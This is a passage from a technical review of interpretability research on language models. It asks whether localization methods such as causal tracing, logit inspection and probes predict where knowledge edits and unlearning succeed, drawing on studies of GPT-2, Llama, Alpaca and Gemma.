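The second study, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the average tracing effect across layers with the average success of edits in two larger models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. The correlation was low in Dream because edits kept working in later layers, where the tracing effect had already declined. Poor localization is an unlikely cause, because two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in that model. The tracing and editing results come from different sets of facts, so even the correlation of 0.98 shows only that the two averages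 vary similarly across layers, not that a fact's own tracing scores predict where to edit it.

### What the mismatch implies about templates

Hase and colleagues did not test whether fixed templates cause the mismatch between tracing and editing. They traced each fact with one prompt and didn't compare results across templates. They also didn't separate facts that GPT-J recalls from answers it could produce from cues in the subject's name or the prompt's wording. Their result is therefore no evidence that CounterFact's templates misled causal tracing.

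The mismatch also appeared with ordinary questions in the ZSRE experiment, which gives some reason to look for a different cause. But ZSRE contains different facts as well as different wording, and each trace still depends on how its question is phrased.

Templates could nevertheless make the relationship between tracing scores and edit success look weaker than it is. The tracing peak for the Eiffel Tower moved when Benz and colleagues reworded the sentence. If such shifts are common, a trace from one prompt is an unreliable estimate of where a model carries a fact. Averaging each fact's traces over several paraphrases would give a steadier estimate, and researchers could then test whether it predicts edit success better. They could also repeat the comparison separately for the PRISM groups of recalled and guessed answers. Either test should use an edit that often fails, so that success varies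 enough to predict.

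## Other tests of the link between locating and intervening

The comparison by Hase and colleagues covers one kind of score, the tracing effect, and one kind of intervention, a change to MLP weights. The same doubt applies to attention heads and to other ways of choosing a site. A site with a high localization score may not be one where an intervention works. A successful intervention also may not confirm that the unedited model uses that site for the behaviour, because an edit can succeed at a site that had no special role before. The two questions therefore need separate tests.

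### The highest-scoring heads in Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues also used logit inspection to choose heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and then intervened on those heads. They filtered the prompts as they had for the older models, which left 13,120 prompts.

In Llama, only L27H20 stood out, pushing strongly towards the false answer. Several heads shared the support for the true answer, with L28H15 and L31H14 contributing the most. Dotsinski and colleagues switched off L27H20 (α = 0) and, separately, amplified L28H15 and L31H14 (α = 5). They describe both interventions as only mildly effective, with the share of factual answers rising from 15% to 22%. On their repaired set for GPT-2 small, amplification had raised it from 5% to 45%. Adjusting for the different starting points by comparing odds, the odds of a factual answer rose about 15-fold in GPT-2 small and 1.6-fold in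 Llama.

The result for L27H20 is stronger evidence against the scores than the result for L28H15 and L31H14. L27H20 had a high score, yet switching it off changed few answers. L28H15 and L31H14 had low scores, which roughly predicted their weak effect. Other heads may also copy the false answer, as at least four do in GPT-2 small.

Dotsinski and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that logit inspection missed the heads that matter. It measures what a head adds directly to the logits of the two answers, so a head that works by changing what a later layer does could score close to zero. They also cite work suggesting that logit inspection is unreliable in larger models. In Llama, neither answer has a noticeable logit in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appears in the last layer. Dotsinski and colleagues find that jump hard to explain and suspect a process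 that their methods do not detect.

The other explanation is that many heads in Llama share the function, so changing one or two makes little difference. The scores could then be accurate but of little use for choosing where to intervene.

An experiment could help separate these explanations by switching off each head in turn and measuring the change in the final answer, which includes indirect effects. If a few heads with low scores had large effects, logit inspection would have missed them. If no single head mattered much but large groups did, the function would be spread across many heads. Dotsinski and colleagues leave the question open and suggest circuit analysis or the tuned lens, a relative of logit inspection, for future work.

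The intervention might also be unsuitable for these heads. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 suppress the word they attend to, so more attention to "Google" helps "Apple". Suppose L28H15 in Llama instead raises "Apple" by attending to "iPhone". If Dotsinski and colleagues scaled the attention weight on the false answer in Llama, as in GPT-2, they would not have strengthened that contribution.

### What the random-head control shows for GPT-2 small

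In GPT-2 small, the high-scoring heads L10H7 and L11H10 did have an unusual effect on these prompts. When Campregher and colleagues moderately amplified other, randomly chosen heads from the same layers as a control, few answers changed.

However, the control is small. Layers 10 and 11 contain 22 other heads, so if each draw took one head from each layer, the four draws covered about 3% of the 121 possible pairs. They could easily have missed another effective pair, and they did not include heads from earlier layers.

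The prompts also make some effects hard to see. GPT-2 small nearly always gives the false answer before any intervention, so amplifying a head that favours copying, such as L10H0 or L10H10, can hardly change how often it does so. A random head may therefore have a sizeable effect on the logits without changing the answers.

Multiplying attention weights also changes a head more if it already attends to the false answer. At α = 5, a weight of 0.40 grows by 1.60, while a weight of 0.01 grows by only 0.04. A random head that barely attends to "Google" therefore receives a much weaker intervention than L10H7. This is reasonable for finding out which heads suppress copying in the unmodified model, but it leaves open whether changing another head in a different way could produce just as many factual answers.

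### Optimized edits at random heads

According to Hase and colleagues, a successful edit does not by itself establish that editing works better where the localization score is higher, that the edited site is necessary for the change, or that it is the best site to edit. Researchers still often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they have found the right location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch went further than Hase and colleagues and constructed a case in which the evidence from editing looks excellent but does not support the location.

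The task was to make Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers, answer questions more truthfully. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers.

They began with an existing method called inference-time intervention. For every head, it trains a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the head's output whether the model has just read a truthful or an untruthful answer. The method treats the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the location of truthfulness. For each of these heads, it computes the difference between the average output for truthful answers and the average for untruthful ones, then adds a multiple of that difference to the head's output while the model writes. Separate judge models score the resulting answers for truthfulness and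 informativeness. The main measure is the product of the two scores, since a model could avoid all falsehoods by never answering.

With this method, editing the 16 probed heads clearly worked better than editing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch repeated the random choice 16 times and obtained a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference. From these results alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that the probes had located truthfulness.

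But the same statistics determined both the choice of heads and the edit. If a head's outputs barely differ between truthful and untruthful answers, its probe is inaccurate, and the direction computed from those outputs is mostly noise. The random heads may have failed because they received bad edits. To compare locations fairly, one has to find the best edit for each.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits on pairs of answers to the same question x, one truthful (y⁺) and one untruthful (y⁻). The training brings the following quantity as close as possible to a fixed target, 1/(2τ):

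log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

Here π is a probability in the edited model and π₀ the same probability in the original. The truthful answer has to gain on the untruthful one by a set amount. The edit adds this vector to the residual stream in layer l:

⟨a, o⟩ · Σ W_h b_h

The vector o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W_h is the output matrix of head h, and training adjusts a and b_h. The product ⟨a, o⟩ is a single number that sets the strength of the edit at each token. The sum gives the edit's direction and includes only the chosen heads, because b_h is zero for all others.

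The optimized edit at the 16 probed heads worked far better than the original edit. It was about as effective as an optimized edit that could use all the heads in the model, so no edit at the probed heads could be expected to do much better. However, optimized edits at the same 16 random heads that had performed very poorly with the earlier method were often just as effective.

Wang and Veitch then optimized edits separately at each of 24 randomly chosen heads, which addresses the possible objection that 16 heads give an edit too much freedom. Five single-head edits matched the edit to the whole model, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of the 1,024 heads would do equally well. It makes little sense to call any one of them the place where the model stores truthfulness.

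Location still mattered somewhat, since the other 19 heads did not match the whole-model edit. The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of given answers instead of having the model write its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" and not for what it writes, but they caution that this evidence isn't rigorous either.

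The formula also suggests that the edits were less local than they sound. Training restricts b_h to the chosen heads, but a can draw on every head in the layer. An edit at one random head could use information from the other 31 heads to set its strength, and the chosen head would determine only what the edit can write. A stricter test would also restrict a, but this would not restore the case for the probed heads, because the successful heads came from a random sample.

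The experiment does not test CounterFact. It measures truthfulness across many questions, which is a broader behaviour than recalling a single fact, and it selects heads with probes instead of causal tracing or Δcofa. Applying the test to the Redefine prompts would require optimizing an edit at randomly chosen heads in GPT-2 small and comparing the number of factual answers with the result for L10H7 and L11H10. Campregher and colleagues' control does not make this comparison because it used the same multiplication for every head.

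ROME comes closer to the comparison that Wang and Veitch call for, because it fits its edit to whichever layer it changes. It succeeds across most layers of GPT-J, much as the optimized edits succeed at random heads.

How much this matters depends on what the localization claim is for. If the aim is only to change the model's behaviour, it is enough to find a site where an edit works. Someone who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads needs the stronger result that the behaviour cannot change without those heads. Wang and Veitch changed the behaviour by editing random heads instead, which is a counterexample to that stronger claim.

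### Editing the blocks that look up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that locating knowledge can help in changing it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, they study editing and unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge). They agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but argue that choosing the site in a different way makes edits more durable.

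Guo and colleagues group causal tracing with attribution patching, a faster approximation, under the name output tracing, because both rank components by their effect on the final answer. A component can rank highly because it moves a fact to the end of the prompt or puts it in the required form. If an edit changes only that step, the fact may remain in the model's internal states, and the model could still use it to answer another kind of question. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for what they call the fact lookup blocks, the MLP blocks that add facts to the subject's representation. Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment.

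The researchers used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and two sets of facts. The first set pairs 1,567 athletes with one of three sports. The researchers trained probes to read the sport from the model's internal states and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other models.

CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they located its lookup blocks in two steps. They first found the heads and MLP blocks that directly affect the difference between the logits of the correct answer and an incorrect one. They then corrupted the path from each MLP block to those components and selected the blocks for which this changed the logit difference by more than 0.02. This procedure also measures a block's effect on the answer, but only the part that passes through the components that extract the fact.

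The comparison sites were components chosen by output tracing, random components, all MLP blocks and the whole model. The localized and random selections had the same number of trainable parameters. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the models to forget which athletes play basketball. They then tested them with the original prompt and with a multiple-choice question offering four sports. The last two columns give the accuracy on the remaining athletes and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

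| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

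Lower is better in the two basketball columns. After training at the components chosen by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt but still chose it in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions, so the unlearning had mostly affected one way of asking. After training at the fact lookup blocks, it chose the right sport in 11.0% of the multiple-choice questions.

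Training the whole model closed most of that gap. It lowered the multiple-choice figure to 19.6%, 8.6 points above the result for the lookup blocks, with a small loss of other knowledge. The table is therefore strong evidence against choosing sites by output tracing, but weaker evidence for choosing the lookup blocks over no localization.

The random components are a weak baseline because the training hardly worked on them, even with the original prompt. In their editing experiments, Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing rates for random components. They also report that the best rate depends strongly on the site. If they set the rates for this experiment in the same way, the random components may have failed because the edit was badly fitted, the problem Wang and Veitch identified.

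### How well the edits survive rewording and relearning

Guo and colleagues edited models to assign a false sport to 16 or 64 athletes, training on the single template "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". Edits to every set of components they tried were nearly perfect on that template, just as ROME achieves high rewrite scores at almost any layer. The choice of components made a difference only when the format changed. On multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup blocks produced the new answer more than 40% more often than edits to other components, averaged over the three models. But when they changed every athlete in one sport to golf, edits to most components worked about equally well, and the lookup blocks had only a slight advantage.

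On CounterFact, the researchers edited 16 or 64 facts that the model had given a probability above 50%. Editing the lookup blocks again gave the best results on multiple-choice questions. It also did better on CounterFact's own paraphrase prompts and caused fewer unwanted changes to neighbouring facts. The one exception was that editing random components did better on the paraphrases when the researchers edited 64 facts in four successive batches.

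The multiple-choice questions are a harder test of wording than the paraphrases because the model has to choose from a list instead of completing a sentence. Edits at one site can work as well as edits at any other on CounterFact's main prompts and still fail in this format. Hase and colleagues used the main prompts and paraphrases, so their results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues.

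Unlike Hase and colleagues, Guo and colleagues chose one set of components for a whole group of facts, so their results do not show that a fact's own location predicts where to edit it.

To find out whether an edit had removed knowledge or only hidden it, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The halves were independent, so retraining on one should not restore correct answers for the other unless the model still had that knowledge. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits at sites chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks.

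This result applies only to the athletes. The CounterFact facts were too hard to relearn after edits at any of the sites, so the test could not distinguish between the sites. Relearning was also uninformative when the edits changed all the athletes in one sport to golf, since a model that relearns "basketball" for half the players can apply it to the rest.

Probes supplied further evidence, but part of it follows from the experiment's design. Probes in early layers could still identify the original sport for almost all edited athletes after edits based on output tracing, and for the fewest after edits to the lookup blocks. The MLP blocks selected by output tracing were mostly in later layers, although causal tracing also selected some early ones, especially in Gemma-2-9B. An edit in layer 20 cannot change a state in layer 5, so the original sport must remain readable there. The multiple-choice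 and relearning results do not have this problem.

Guo and colleagues' explanation is that output tracing directs the edit to the components that extract a fact. For CounterFact, the causal tracing results support this less clearly. For 16 facts, causal tracing selected 30% of the parameters in the extraction MLP blocks and 36% of those in the lookup blocks. The researchers then trained a mask to choose about 6 million weights to switch off within each selection. With causal tracing, the mask covered 0.15% of the extraction MLP weights and 0.13% of the lookup weights. Attribution patching fits the explanation better because it selected 60% of the extraction MLP parameters and only 9% of the lookup parameters.

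Guo and colleagues also used the masks to compare edits of the same size. Edits in the lookup blocks were again the most robust in multiple-choice questions, but they found no significant differences on CounterFact's paraphrase and neighbourhood prompts.

For the sports facts, the benefit might come from editing early MLP blocks in general. Editing random MLP blocks, the baseline, did worse on multiple-choice questions. A closer control would be to edit the same number of consecutive MLP blocks at a similar depth that the probes had not selected. If edits to those blocks lasted just as well, depth would matter more than the lookup role.

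### Models with a known storage location

All these comparisons lack an independent record of where the model stores the knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning, creates that record by choosing which parameters will store new information before the model sees it. Researchers can then check whether a method finds or changes the right parameters.

The alternative would be to run one localization method and treat the parameters it selects as the true location. The paper points out that this is circular, because a second method would then score well just by selecting the same parameters, even if both were wrong. It also cites a 2025 finding that successful unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods select.

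A model of this kind would let researchers test the two questions separately. They could compare a method's scores with the known location, then optimize edits there and at random sites of the same size. If edits at the random sites worked equally well, a successful edit would be poor evidence that the fact is stored at the edited site, even in a model where the location is certain. The results might not carry over directly to GPT-2 or Llama, since ordinary training does not confine a fact to parameters chosen in advance.
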